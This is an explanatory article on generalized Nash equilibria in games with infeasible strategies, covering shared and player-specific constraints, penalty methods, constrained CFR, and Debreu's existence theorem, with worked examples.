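# Equilibria in games where some strategies are infeasible

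## What changes when some strategies are infeasible

The standard model in game theory gives each player a fixed set of strategies to choose from freely. In many situations, however, constraints rule out some strategies, and which ones they rule out can depend on what the other players do. For example, a bidder in an auction cannot spend more than its budget, and the users of a data link cannot together send more than the link can carry.

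Economists built the first general models of such games, in 1952 and 1954, to study competitive markets, and engineers took them up in the 1990s. The subject has a different name in almost every field. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) lists the names pseudo-game, social equilibrium problem, coupled constraint equilibrium problem and abstract economy.

### Nash equilibrium

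Each player $i$ in a game chooses a strategy $x_i$. The list of everyone's choices, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, is a strategy profile, and $x_{-i}$ is the choices of everyone except $i$. Player $i$'s payoff, $u_i(x)$, depends on the whole profile. Some papers use costs to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise, which changes only the sign.

When a player has a finite list of actions, choosing one of them is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the actions, from which the player draws at random. Players draw independently, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities they assign to their actions in it. Each player cares about their expected payoff.

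A best response is a strategy that gives player $i$ the highest payoff available against a given $x_{-i}$. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
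|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

### Feasible sets and the generalized Nash equilibrium

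To add constraints, replace player $i$'s fixed menu with a feasible set $X_i(x_{-i})$: the strategies that $i$ is allowed to use, given what the others play. A profile $x^*$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$x_i^* \in X_i(x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \ \text{ for every } x_i \in X_i(x_{-i}^*).$$

Constraints can both remove and add equilibria. An equilibrium must be feasible, which can rule out equilibria of the unconstrained game. But players can deviate only to feasible strategies, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if a player would do better with a strategy that the constraints forbid.

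In this model, players choose simultaneously, even though one player's choice can affect which strategies are available to the others. A move in chess also affects the opponent's options, but the opponent sees it before choosing. Because players in this model can't see each other's choices first, some theorists have refused to call it a game.

If mutual defection is banned in the Prisoner's Dilemma and players use only pure strategies, the old equilibrium is no longer available. When player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, the payoffs are 5 and 0. Player 1 would fall to 3 by cooperating, so has no reason to switch. Player 2 would rise from 0 to 1 by defecting, but cannot, because that leads to the banned outcome. This profile is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, and so is the one with the roles reversed. Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium, because either player can move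 from 3 to 5 by defecting alone, which is allowed.

So the ban removes one equilibrium and creates two. The game and the rule are both symmetric, but the payoffs in the new equilibria are very unequal, and the definition doesn't determine which player gets 0.

If an equilibrium of the original game satisfies a new constraint, it remains an equilibrium under that constraint, because the constraint can only remove possible deviations. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals from a common source such as a traffic light. The same reasoning applies to Nash equilibrium.

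### Who the constraint binds

An own-strategy constraint depends only on the player's own choice, so the player's feasible set is the same whatever the others do. A bidder's budget is a common example, provided that it limits the bid itself and doesn't depend on rivals' bids. Under such constraints, the problem is an ordinary Nash equilibrium problem with smaller strategy sets.

A constraint is coupled when a player's feasible set depends on the other players' choices. A coupled constraint that is the same for everyone is a shared constraint, such as the capacity of a communication link or a cap on total pollution in a region. A single set $C$ of permitted profiles then determines every player's feasible set, so $X_i(x_{-i})$ contains exactly those $x_i$ for which $(x_i, x_{-i})$ lies in $C$. The ban on one cell in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a shared constraint.

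A shared constraint formally appears in every player's problem, even if that player has no influence on it. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives an example with three racing cars, in which Cars 2 and 3 are in one lane and Car 2 must not pass Car 3. This constraint is also part of Car 1's problem, although Car 1 drives in the other lane and cannot affect it.

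The remaining kind is the player-specific constraint, which binds only one player but depends on what the others do. Researchers have modelled a driver's duty to keep clear of another car as both a shared and a player-specific constraint. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats collision avoidance as a constraint shared by two vehicles. Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, instead put the duty on whichever car is behind, with a smooth transition function that extends it to both cars as they draw level. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2020) explicitly assigns the duty to one of two agents and uses an adjustable parameter to shift the burden towards the other.

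Player-specific constraints arise in telecommunications as well as traffic. Facchinei and Kanzow describe broadband lines bundled in one telephone cable, where the signal in each wire interferes with the others. Engineers treat each wire as a player that minimises its transmission power while reaching a required data rate. The power a wire needs depends on the power in the other wires, but each wire has to guarantee only its own rate. In practice, a single operator computes the equilibrium and sets the power levels, so nobody actually plays the game.

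The distinction between shared and individual constraints matters because a deviation needs to satisfy only the constraints of the player who deviates, as *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) points out. If only the following car has to keep its distance, the leading car may brake even if this violates the follower's constraint. Under a shared constraint, the same braking would be infeasible.

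If the ban in the Prisoner's Dilemma applies only to player 2, then player 2 may not defect when player 1 defects, but player 1 may choose either strategy. The outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates is still an equilibrium. The outcome in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects is not, because player 1 can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Player 1 may do so even though this puts player 2 in violation of the ban, but that violation prevents the resulting profile from being an equilibrium.

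One can always turn player-specific constraints into a shared one by taking the set of profiles that satisfy everyone's constraints and imposing it on all players. Braouezec and Kiani (2023), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, derive shared constraints this way instead of taking them as given. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) shows that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium after the conversion. New equilibria can also appear, because each player must now respect the others' constraints too and so has fewer deviations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the conversion makes the outcome that player 1 had been free to leave an equilibrium again.

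Player-specific constraints can also leave a player with no feasible strategy after the others make permitted moves. Shared constraints mostly avoid this, because a player at a feasible profile can always keep their current strategy. Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) note in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* that all the standard existence theorems assume that every player always has a feasible strategy. This assumption is often harmless. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) justifies it by letting every player take a "void action", with no benefit and no cost, whatever the others do.

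### Banned outcomes and limits on average cost

When players randomise, a constraint can apply to each outcome separately or to an average over outcomes. These two kinds of constraint are easy to confuse, but they permit quite different behaviour.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Phi-Equilibria*, work with averages. They give each player $i$ a cost $c_i(a)$ for every outcome $a$. If $z(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$, the constraint is

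$$\sum_a z(a)\, c_i(a) \le 0.$$

A constraint on expected cost allows low-cost outcomes to offset high-cost ones. In one example, one outcome has cost 1 and another has cost $-\tfrac12$. A distribution that puts probability $\tfrac13$ on the first and $\tfrac23$ on the second has an expected cost of zero, so it satisfies the constraint.

A ban allows no such trade. Boufous and colleagues describe two drivers at an intersection who can each wait or go, and require that the outcomes "both go" and "both wait" have probability zero. They also mention a softer rule, which keeps the probability of some event below a threshold $\delta$. This rule is equivalent to a constraint on expected cost. If the event has cost $1-\delta$ and everything else has cost $-\delta$, the expected cost is the event's probability minus $\delta$, so requiring it to be at most zero caps the probability at $\delta$. Setting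 $\delta$ to zero recovers the ban.

The choice matters a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose player 1 defects with probability $q_1$ and player 2 independently defects with probability $q_2$, so both defect with probability $q_1 q_2$. If mutual defection is banned, this product must be zero, so at least one player has to cooperate for certain. The other then defects for certain, so allowing mixed strategies adds no equilibria beyond the two in which one player defects and the other cooperates.

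If the ban is replaced with a cap of $\tfrac14$ on the probability that both players defect, there are infinitely many equilibria. Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against any mixture, so each player raises its own probability of defecting, $q_i$, as far as the cap allows, and every pair with $q_1 q_2 = \tfrac14$ is an equilibrium. At one extreme, player 1 always defects and player 2 defects a quarter of the time, which gives them expected payoffs of 4 and 0.25. In the middle, both defect half the time and get 2.25 each. In all of these equilibria, mutual defection, which the rule is meant to restrain, happens in a quarter of plays. That may be fine for a budget that averages out over many auctions, but it usually isn't for a collision.

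### An example with a continuum of equilibria

Constraints on strategies that vary continuously are the usual case in economics and engineering, and Facchinei and Kanzow supply an example that is small enough to solve by hand. Each of two players chooses one number:

$$\text{Player 1: } \min_{x_1}\ (x_1 - 1)^2 \qquad \text{Player 2: } \min_{x_2}\ (x_2 - \tfrac12)^2 \qquad \text{both subject to } x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

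For example, two players might share a link with one unit of capacity. Player 1 would ideally use the whole unit, and player 2 would ideally use half. Each player's payoff depends only on their own use, so they affect each other only because their combined use cannot exceed the capacity.

Suppose player 2 has chosen $x_2$. Player 1 can choose anything up to $1 - x_2$ and wants to be as close to 1 as possible. If $x_2 \le 0$, player 1's best response is 1. (The formal problem allows negative numbers, though the story about a link does not.) If $x_2 \ge 0$, the best response is $1 - x_2$. Player 2's best response is $\tfrac12$ if $x_1 \le \tfrac12$, and $1 - x_1$ if $x_1$ is larger.

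Every equilibrium uses all the capacity, so it has the form $(a, 1-a)$. If some capacity were unused, the constraint would bind neither player, and each player's best response would be its ideal point. But the ideal points are 1 and $\tfrac12$, which add up to more than the capacity.

The generalized Nash equilibria are the profiles $(a, 1-a)$ for every $a$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1. If $a$ were above 1, player 1 would cut back, which is always feasible. If $a$ were below $\tfrac12$, player 2 would hold more than half and would also cut back. Between those limits, each player has at most what it wants, so using less would not help, and using more would break the constraint.

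At $(0.7, 0.3)$, for instance, player 1 has a cost of 0.09 and player 2 a cost of 0.04. Both want more, but neither can take more while the other's choice is fixed. At $(1, 0)$ player 1 has everything it wants and player 2 has a cost of 0.25, and at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the positions are reversed. The multipliers, which measure how much each player would gain per unit from a small increase in capacity, also change from point to point. The definition of equilibrium does not distinguish between these points.

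The continuum of equilibria depends on the constraint being shared. If only player 2 has to respect the capacity, player 1 takes 1 regardless, player 2 is left with 0, and $(1, 0)$ is the only equilibrium. If only player 1 has to respect it, player 2 takes $\tfrac12$ and the only equilibrium is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. These two points are the ends of the segment, and all the points between them are also equilibria when both players must respect the capacity.

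### Why a payoff of minus infinity is no substitute

One could try to avoid the new definition by keeping the ordinary game, giving players a payoff of $-\infty$ whenever the profile violates the shared constraint, and looking for ordinary Nash equilibria.

Assigning a payoff of $-\infty$ to infeasible profiles correctly rules out infeasible deviations, since no player gains by moving from a finite payoff to $-\infty$. But a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game can itself be infeasible. If a profile violates the constraint so badly that no single player can repair it, everyone gets $-\infty$ whichever player deviates, so the profile is an equilibrium. For example, suppose three users each claim the whole capacity of a link. This profile is infeasible in the original game, but it is a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game because even if one user withdraws completely, the other two still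 claim twice what the link can carry.

With two players the same thing can happen if the payoffs have the right shape. Goktas, Parkes and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers*, consider two people dividing a cake. Each asks for a share between 0 and 1, and the shares may not add up to more than 1. A player who asks for $s$ while the other asks for $t$ gets the payoff

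$$s^2 - \frac{1}{1 - t^2}.$$

Each player always does better with a larger share, so the generalized Nash equilibria are all the divisions that use up the cake. The second term lowers a player's payoff as the opponent's share grows, and the loss is unbounded as that share approaches 1.

If we drop the constraint and assign $-\infty$ to any pair of requests that exceeds the cake, then $(1, 1)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, even though the two requests total twice the available cake. Player 1 could make the division feasible only by asking for nothing, but the second term is already $-\infty$ when player 2 asks for everything, so player 1 gains nothing by doing this. The same holds for player 2.

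The penalised game adds only one spurious equilibrium, $(1, 1)$, although Goktas and colleagues list every profile in which at least one person asks for the whole cake. At $(\tfrac12, 1)$, for example, player 2 can lower its request to $\tfrac12$, which makes the division feasible and raises its payoff from $-\infty$ to about $-1.08$, so that profile is not an equilibrium. Still, $(1, 1)$ is enough to establish their point that the penalised game and the constrained game have different solutions.

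In the link example with two users, by contrast, the substitute gives the right answer, since either player can always restore feasibility at a finite cost. A large enough finite fine $F$, charged to each player whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, also works. On the segment of equilibria nobody's cost exceeds $\tfrac14$, so with any $F$ above $\tfrac14$ nobody prefers to break the limit, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the generalized ones. A fine of $F = \tfrac19$ removes some of these equilibria and adds a new one. Only the splits with $a$ between $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac56$ survive, because outside that range one player would rather pay the fine. The new equilibrium is $(1, \tfrac12)$, where both players take what they want and pay the fine.

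The right size for a fine thus depends on the payoffs, but how the fine grows with the violation also matters. Reulke and colleagues prove that, as the weight on a penalty grows without limit, a generalized Nash equilibrium survives if payoffs do not change too steeply around it and the penalty grows at least in proportion to the deviation. A smooth penalty can fail however heavy it is. In their counterexample, the profile $(0, 0)$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium because neither player has any other feasible strategy there. The penalty on player 1 is the square of the violation, which is almost flat near zero, so player 1 gains more from a tiny violation than the penalty takes away. As the weight increases, the equilibria of the penalised games approach a segment of profiles that does not include $(0, 0)$.

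## Constraints on a player's own strategy alone

When the probability of mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma was capped at $\tfrac14$, there were infinitely many equilibria, one for each pair of defection probabilities whose product is $\tfrac14$. Suppose instead that each player may defect with probability at most $\tfrac12$, whatever the other does. Each player then defects exactly half the time and gets an expected payoff of 2.25. Mutual defection still happens in a quarter of plays, but this is now the only equilibrium, because the players no longer share a cap.

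When each player's constraints apply only to their own strategy, most of the standard theory still holds, because a player's feasible set doesn't change when the others change their play. There can still be several equilibria, as in ordinary games.

### Why an equilibrium still exists

Nash's existence proof requires each player to choose from a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set (convex meaning that it contains every mixture of its members). Each player's payoff must be continuous, and linear in the player's own strategy. The set of all mixed strategies meets the conditions on the set, as do many smaller sets. For example, a limit on expected cost is a linear constraint, so the mixed strategies that satisfy it still form a convex set.

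The proof maps each profile to the players' best responses and uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some profile is a best response to itself. The theorem applies under two conditions. First, a mixture of two best responses must also be a best response, which holds because the feasible sets are convex and each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy. Second, if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the best responses must be a best response to the limit of the profiles. When the feasible sets are fixed, this follows from the continuity of payoffs alone, since any deviation available at the limit is also available at every profile in the sequence.

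Without convexity an equilibrium may not exist. In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the row player must choose Heads with probability either at most $\tfrac14$ or at least $\tfrac34$. The column player is willing to mix only if the row player mixes evenly, which the constraint forbids. If the column player doesn't mix, the row player copies its choice, and the column player then wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium.

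### The linear programme for zero-sum games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let $A$ be the matrix of the row player's payoffs, and let $x$ and $y$ be the row and column players' mixed strategies. The row player's expected payoff is then $x^\top A y$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the column player can limit the row player. This number is the value of the game. *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (Madani, Lisser and Toffano, 2026) recounts that Sion later extended the theorem to any compact convex strategy sets, which covers constraints on a player's own strategy. Every equilibrium of such a game therefore gives the same payoffs.

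Linear constraints also keep the game easy to solve. Write the feasible sets as

$$X = \{x \ge 0 : Bx \le b\}, \qquad Y = \{y \ge 0 : Ey \ge f\},$$

where the inequalities include the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The row player wants to maximise, over $x$ in $X$, the minimum of $x^\top A y$ over $y$ in $Y$. For a fixed $x$, the inner minimisation is a linear programme, and duality turns it into a maximisation with the same value. *On the Performance of Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* (2013) uses this step to merge the two problems into one:

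$$\max_{x,\,z \ge 0}\ f^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\top z \le A^\top x,\quad Bx \le b.$$

The same reasoning gives the column player's problem:

$$\min_{y,\,s \ge 0}\ b^\top s \quad \text{subject to} \quad B^\top s \ge A y,\quad Ey \ge f.$$

Each programme is the dual of the other, so they have the same optimal value, and an optimal $x$ together with an optimal $y$ is an equilibrium. The entries of $s$ and $z$ are the multipliers on the row player's and column player's constraints, respectively. Each extra constraint adds only one inequality to one programme and one variable to the other. The derivation requires $Y$ to be the same for every $x$, so it doesn't apply to zero-sum games with coupled constraints.

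*A Note on Minimax (Maximin) Programming* (1976) credits the equivalence between linear programming and constrained matrix games to Charnes, who published it in 1953. Operations researchers could use it for problems like the one in *A Generalized Lagrange-Multiplier Method for Constrained Matrix Games*, in which two sides each divide limited resources among battlefields, supply routes or marketing ventures.

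### Matching pennies with a cap

In ordinary matching pennies both players mix evenly and the value is 0. Now suppose the row player may choose Heads with probability at most $\tfrac14$. If $p$ is that probability, the row player gets $2p-1$ against Heads and $1-2p$ against Tails, so its programme is

$$\max\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le 2p-1,\quad v \le 1-2p,\quad 0 \le p \le \tfrac14.$$

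For any $p$ below $\tfrac12$, the first inequality is tighter, so the row player raises $p$ to the cap and the value falls from 0 to $-\tfrac12$.

Let $q$ be the probability that the column player chooses Heads, $w$ the variable that belongs to the requirement that the row player's probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda$ the multiplier on the cap. The dual is

$$\min\ w + \tfrac14\lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad w + \lambda \ge 2q-1,\quad w \ge 1-2q,\quad \lambda \ge 0,\quad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

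The solution is $q = 1$, $w = -1$ and $\lambda = 2$, which again gives $-1 + \tfrac24 = -\tfrac12$. The column player, who has no constraint, switches from an even mix to always playing Heads, because the row player must now play Tails at least three quarters of the time.

A multiplier of 2 means that raising the cap by 0.01 would raise the value by 0.02. It is also the penalty on Heads that would make the cap unnecessary. Against a column player who always shows Heads, the row player gets 1 from Heads and $-1$ from Tails. With a penalty of 2 on Heads, both give $-1$, so the row player has no reason to exceed the cap. Once the cap reaches $\tfrac12$, it no longer matters and the multiplier is zero.

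In a zero-sum game, a constraint can never help the player it binds, since it only removes options from that player's maximisation. In other games it can help, as the private caps in the Prisoner's Dilemma did by raising both players' payoffs from 1 to 2.25.

The jamming paper gives a practical example of a limit on an average. A transmitter chooses a data rate, and a jammer chooses how much power to use, subject to a limit on its average power. Faster transmissions tolerate less interference. With Wi-Fi rates of 6 to 54 megabits per second, a jammer that stays silent one ninth of the time can hold the transmitter to an average of 6. A transmission at 54 gets through only during the silences, and the jammer divides the rest of its time among power levels so that no slower rate does better. Randomising cuts the average power the jammer needs by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 16, depending on the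 rate it wants to force.

### Best responses that have to be mixed

Without constraints, a test for Nash equilibrium only needs to check pure deviations. The payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its actions, so no mixture does better than the best action in it. But this argument assumes that the player is allowed to play that action with probability 1.

In capped matching pennies, suppose the row player always shows Tails and the column player always shows Heads, so the row player gets $-1$. No feasible pure deviation helps either player, because Tails is the row player's only feasible pure strategy and the column player already wins every time. Yet the row player can raise its payoff to $-\tfrac12$ by showing Heads a quarter of the time. Checking infeasible pure deviations too doesn't solve the problem, because it rejects the true equilibrium, where the row player would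 prefer to play Heads for certain.

The correct test uses the corners of the feasible set. A linear payoff always reaches its maximum over a polytope (a bounded set with flat faces) at a corner, and constraints can create corners that are mixed strategies. Here the corners are Tails and the mixture with Heads at $\tfrac14$. Treating each as an action gives an ordinary game, with these payoffs to the row player:

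| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Tails** | −1 | 1 |
| **Row plays Heads with probability ¼** | −½ | ½ |

Heads is better for the column player in both rows, and the row player's best reply to it is the mixture.

This conversion works for any linear constraints on a player's own strategy, but the new game can be enormous. With one limit on expected cost, each new corner mixes just two actions, so the number of corners grows at most with the square of the number of actions. Separate caps on many actions can create far more corners. If a player has 20 actions and may put probability at most $\tfrac1{10}$ on each, every corner spreads the probability evenly over ten of them, which makes 184,756 corners.

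A linear programme can find a best response without listing the corners. Bernasconi and colleagues use this to compute correlated equilibria. Their programme has few variables but possibly exponentially many inequalities, one for each corner of a polytope of deviations. The ellipsoid method can solve it without listing them all, as long as a subroutine can find an inequality that the current candidate violates. Their subroutine is a smaller linear programme that finds the most profitable deviation. They also show that when each player's costs depend only on its own actions, independent learning leads to a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to deviate before they see their signals.

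Mixed best responses are a bigger problem for double-oracle methods, which start with a few strategies per player and repeatedly add a best response. These methods are fast when a quick search over pure strategies finds the best response. With constraints, each best response can require solving a linear programme about as large as the one for the whole game, according to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2018).

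### Large sequential games

Davis and colleagues wanted to solve games such as poker, in which players move in turn without seeing everything that has happened. A vector $x$ can describe a player's plan. It has one entry for each sequence of that player's own actions, which gives the probability that the player chooses every action in the sequence when the chance arises. The expected payoff is then $x^\top A y$ again, and the linear programme still works in principle. But two-player limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{17}$ states, far too many for the linear programme to handle in practice.

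A common alternative is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which an algorithm plays the game against itself over many rounds. At each decision point, it tracks each action's regret, which is the running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use. In the next round, it plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. After $T$ rounds, the average strategies are within order $1/\sqrt T$ of a Nash equilibrium. Because CFR updates each decision point separately, it cannot directly enforce a constraint that involves many of them at once.

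Constrained CFR turns such constraints into charges. If the constraints are $f_k(x) \le 0$, with each $f_k$ convex, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \ x^\top A y - \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x).$$

In each round, the unconstrained player runs ordinary CFR. Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ then rises in proportion to the violation of its constraint, or falls if the constraint has slack, but stays between 0 and a ceiling $\beta$. The constrained player also runs CFR, but with each action's value reduced by $\lambda_k$ times the rate at which that action increases $f_k$. The algorithm needs extra memory proportional to the number of constraints.

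The payoffs of the average strategies approach the best achievable under the constraints at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate. The constraint violation shrinks at that rate too, but an error of up to the range of payoffs divided by $\beta$ can remain. This error disappears if the Slater condition holds and $\beta$ is larger than every multiplier at the solution.

In capped matching pennies, where the multiplier is 2, a ceiling of 1 would be too low. Each extra unit of Heads, up to an even mix, would raise the row player's guaranteed payoff by 2 and add a penalty of at most 1, so the row player would ignore the cap and mix evenly. The right ceiling is usually unknown in advance, so Davis and colleagues suggest starting with any value and doubling it if the average multiplier ends up close to the ceiling. The guarantee covers only the average strategy, so individual rounds can still break the constraints,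 but this hardly matters if the self-play happens inside a computer.

They tested the method on a game in which an evader tries to cross a grid without meeting a patroller, who must keep the probability of failing to return to base below a set bound. After 100,000 rounds on a 16 by 8 grid, the strategies were within 0.001 of the risk bound, and their exploitability (how much players could gain by deviating) was within 0.001 of that of the linear programme's solution. For an error of 0.001, constrained CFR was already faster at this size than a commercial linear-programming solver. On a 20 by 10 grid, where a strategy has about 25,000 entries, the solver took more than ten times as long as even a high-precision run of constrained CFR. These games are tiny compared with Texas hold'em, so the case for using the method at that scale rests on how CFR itself has performed.

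A second experiment used constraints to represent knowledge about an opponent in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Players who fold don't show their cards, so past games reveal only part of the opponent's strategy. Davis and colleagues turned the observations into confidence intervals for how often certain events happen, and required the opponent's modelled strategy to fit them. With 99% intervals, the resulting counter-strategy did better on average than equilibrium play after fewer than 100 observed games, and did so consistently after fewer than 200. With narrower intervals, the results were poor and erratic when there was little data but improved faster as data accumulated. The intervals often contradicted each other slightly, so no strategy satisfied them all. The algorithm still worked because the ceiling on the multipliers kept the penalties from growing forever.

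### Potential games

Outside zero-sum games, a single linear programme is generally not enough. In potential games, such as standard models of traffic congestion, one function $\Phi$, the potential, records every player's gain or loss from a unilateral change. If players minimise costs, any feasible profile at which no player can lower $\Phi$ alone is an equilibrium, so one can search for equilibria by gradient descent, which lowers $\Phi$ in small steps. The search may miss the lowest point of $\Phi$ because $\Phi$ is not convex in all the strategies together. But $\Phi$ is linear in each player's own mixed strategy, so a player who cannot improve with a small feasible step cannot improve with a large one either.

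Patris, Stavroulakis and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints*, add constraints $g_{i,m}(x_i) \le 0$ on each player $i$. They work with the function

$$\Phi(x) + \sum_{i,m} \lambda_{i,m}\, g_{i,m}(x_i) - \mu \|\lambda\|^2.$$

In each round, the multipliers take the values that maximise this function, and then every player independently takes a gradient step that depends on its own cost and constraints. The last term, with a small positive $\mu$, keeps the multipliers from growing without limit. A violated constraint gets the multiplier $g_{i,m}/(2\mu)$, and a satisfied one gets zero. Substituting these values back gives $\Phi$ plus the squared violations divided by $4\mu$, so the method amounts to a smooth penalty that is very small for small violations.

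If the constraints are convex and smooth, and each player has a strategy that satisfies its own constraints with some slack, then after order $1/\epsilon^6$ rounds at least one of the profiles visited violates the constraints by at most order $\epsilon$. At that profile, no player can gain more than order $\epsilon$ by deviating, even to a strategy that violates the constraints by up to $\epsilon$.

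At this rate, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 takes about a million rounds, before counting constants, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 takes a trillion. Two of the six powers of $1/\epsilon$ come from gradient descent, and the other four appear because $\mu$ has to shrink along with $\epsilon$, which makes the fine steeper and the safe step size smaller. Since the constraints are private, players could avoid the fine by moving to the nearest point of their own feasible set after each step. Their strategies would then always be feasible, and the standard bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$ steps would apply, although each step would require solving a small optimisation problem.

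Patris and colleagues tested their method on five drivers, each with a personal fuel allowance, who choose among four routes that use 2, 3, 4 or 10 units of fuel. The longest route is a highway on which costs rise more slowly with traffic. Drivers with larger allowances used the longer routes more. The experiment had few players and no competing algorithm, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a real road network.

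## When an equilibrium exists under coupled constraints

Nash's existence proof assumes that each player's feasible set is fixed. The proof can fail under a coupled constraint, because a player's feasible set may expand or shrink suddenly as the others change their strategies. Some very simple games then have no equilibrium. Existence theorems for coupled constraints therefore need conditions on how each feasible set changes with the other players' strategies.

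### Debreu's theorem

Debreu (1952), in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem*, proved the first existence result for generalized games. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, put it in the simpler form that most later work uses. Each player $i$ has a fixed set $K_i$ of conceivable strategies, and the others' choices determine which part of it, $X_i(x_{-i})$, is feasible. A generalized Nash equilibrium exists if the following holds for every player:

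- $K_i$ is nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded).
- $X_i(x_{-i})$ is nonempty, closed and convex for every $x_{-i}$ that the others could conceivably choose.
- $X_i(x_{-i})$ varies continuously with $x_{-i}$, which means that it is both upper and lower semicontinuous.
- The payoff $u_i$ is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in $x_i$.

A payoff is quasi-concave if a mixture of two strategies never yields less than the worse of the two. Every concave function has this property, and so does a bell curve, which has a single peak but isn't concave.

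Let $x_{-i}^k$ be a sequence that converges to $x_{-i}$. Upper semicontinuity means that any limit of feasible strategies along the sequence is feasible at $x_{-i}$: if $y^k \in X_i(x_{-i}^k)$ and $y^k \to y$, then $y \in X_i(x_{-i})$. (For closed sets inside a compact one, this is equivalent to the usual definition.) Lower semicontinuity means that every strategy feasible at $x_{-i}$ is the limit of feasible strategies along the sequence: for each $y \in X_i(x_{-i})$ there are $y^k \in X_i(x_{-i}^k)$ with $y^k \to y$.

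*Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dutang, 2013) shows that a set-valued map can have either kind of semicontinuity without the other. A map that equals $\{0\}$ everywhere except at one point, where it equals $[-1,1]$, is upper but not lower semicontinuous. Swapping the two sets makes it lower but not upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity is rarely a problem in practice, because it holds whenever the constraints are weak inequalities on continuous functions, but lower semicontinuity is harder to guarantee.

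The proof has the same outline as Nash's. Let $B_i(x_{-i})$ be the set of player $i$'s best responses to $x_{-i}$.

1. $B_i(x_{-i})$ is nonempty, because a continuous payoff reaches its maximum on a nonempty compact set.
2. $B_i(x_{-i})$ is convex. If two strategies are both best responses, any mixture of them is feasible because $X_i(x_{-i})$ is convex, and it pays at least as much because the payoff is quasi-concave.
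3. Limits of best responses are best responses. Suppose $x_{-i}^k \to x_{-i}$, each $y^k$ is a best response to $x_{-i}^k$, and $y^k \to y$. By upper semicontinuity, $y$ is feasible. Now take any other strategy $z$ that is feasible at the limit. By lower semicontinuity there are feasible $z^k$ that converge to $z$. Since $u_i(y^k, x_{-i}^k) \ge u_i(z^k, x_{-i}^k)$ for every $k$, continuity gives $u_i(y, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(z, x_{-i})$.
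4. Map each profile $x$ in $K_1 \times \dots \times K_n$ to the set $B_1(x_{-1}) \times \dots \times B_n(x_{-n})$. Steps 1 to 3 are exactly what Kakutani's theorem needs, so some profile $x^*$ belongs to its own image. Each $x_i^*$ is then feasible and a best response, which makes $x^*$ an equilibrium.

Step 3 is Berge's maximum theorem, and it is the only step that uses lower semicontinuity. Without that condition, an attractive deviation could be available at the limit even though no similar deviation was available at the points approaching it. Kakutani's theorem dates from 1941 and, as Debreu (1975) recounts, grew out of a lemma that von Neumann had proved for a model of economic growth.

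The map in step 4 must also be defined at infeasible profiles, since $K_1 \times \dots \times K_n$ contains them. Every player therefore needs a feasible response to every combination of the others' strategies, including combinations that never occur in equilibrium.

Debreu's original version is more general because it replaces convex sets with contractible ones, which can be shrunk continuously to a point within the set. A disc is contractible, but the hole in a ring prevents it from being shrunk this way. Kakutani's theorem requires convex sets, so Debreu used a fixed-point theorem by Begle instead.

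The remaining hypotheses matter even in games without coupled constraints. Facchinei and Kanzow give an example without compactness in which two players may each choose any real number, player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to exceed player 1 by exactly 1. This game has no equilibrium. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) extends the existence theorem considerably, but its result still requires compactness.

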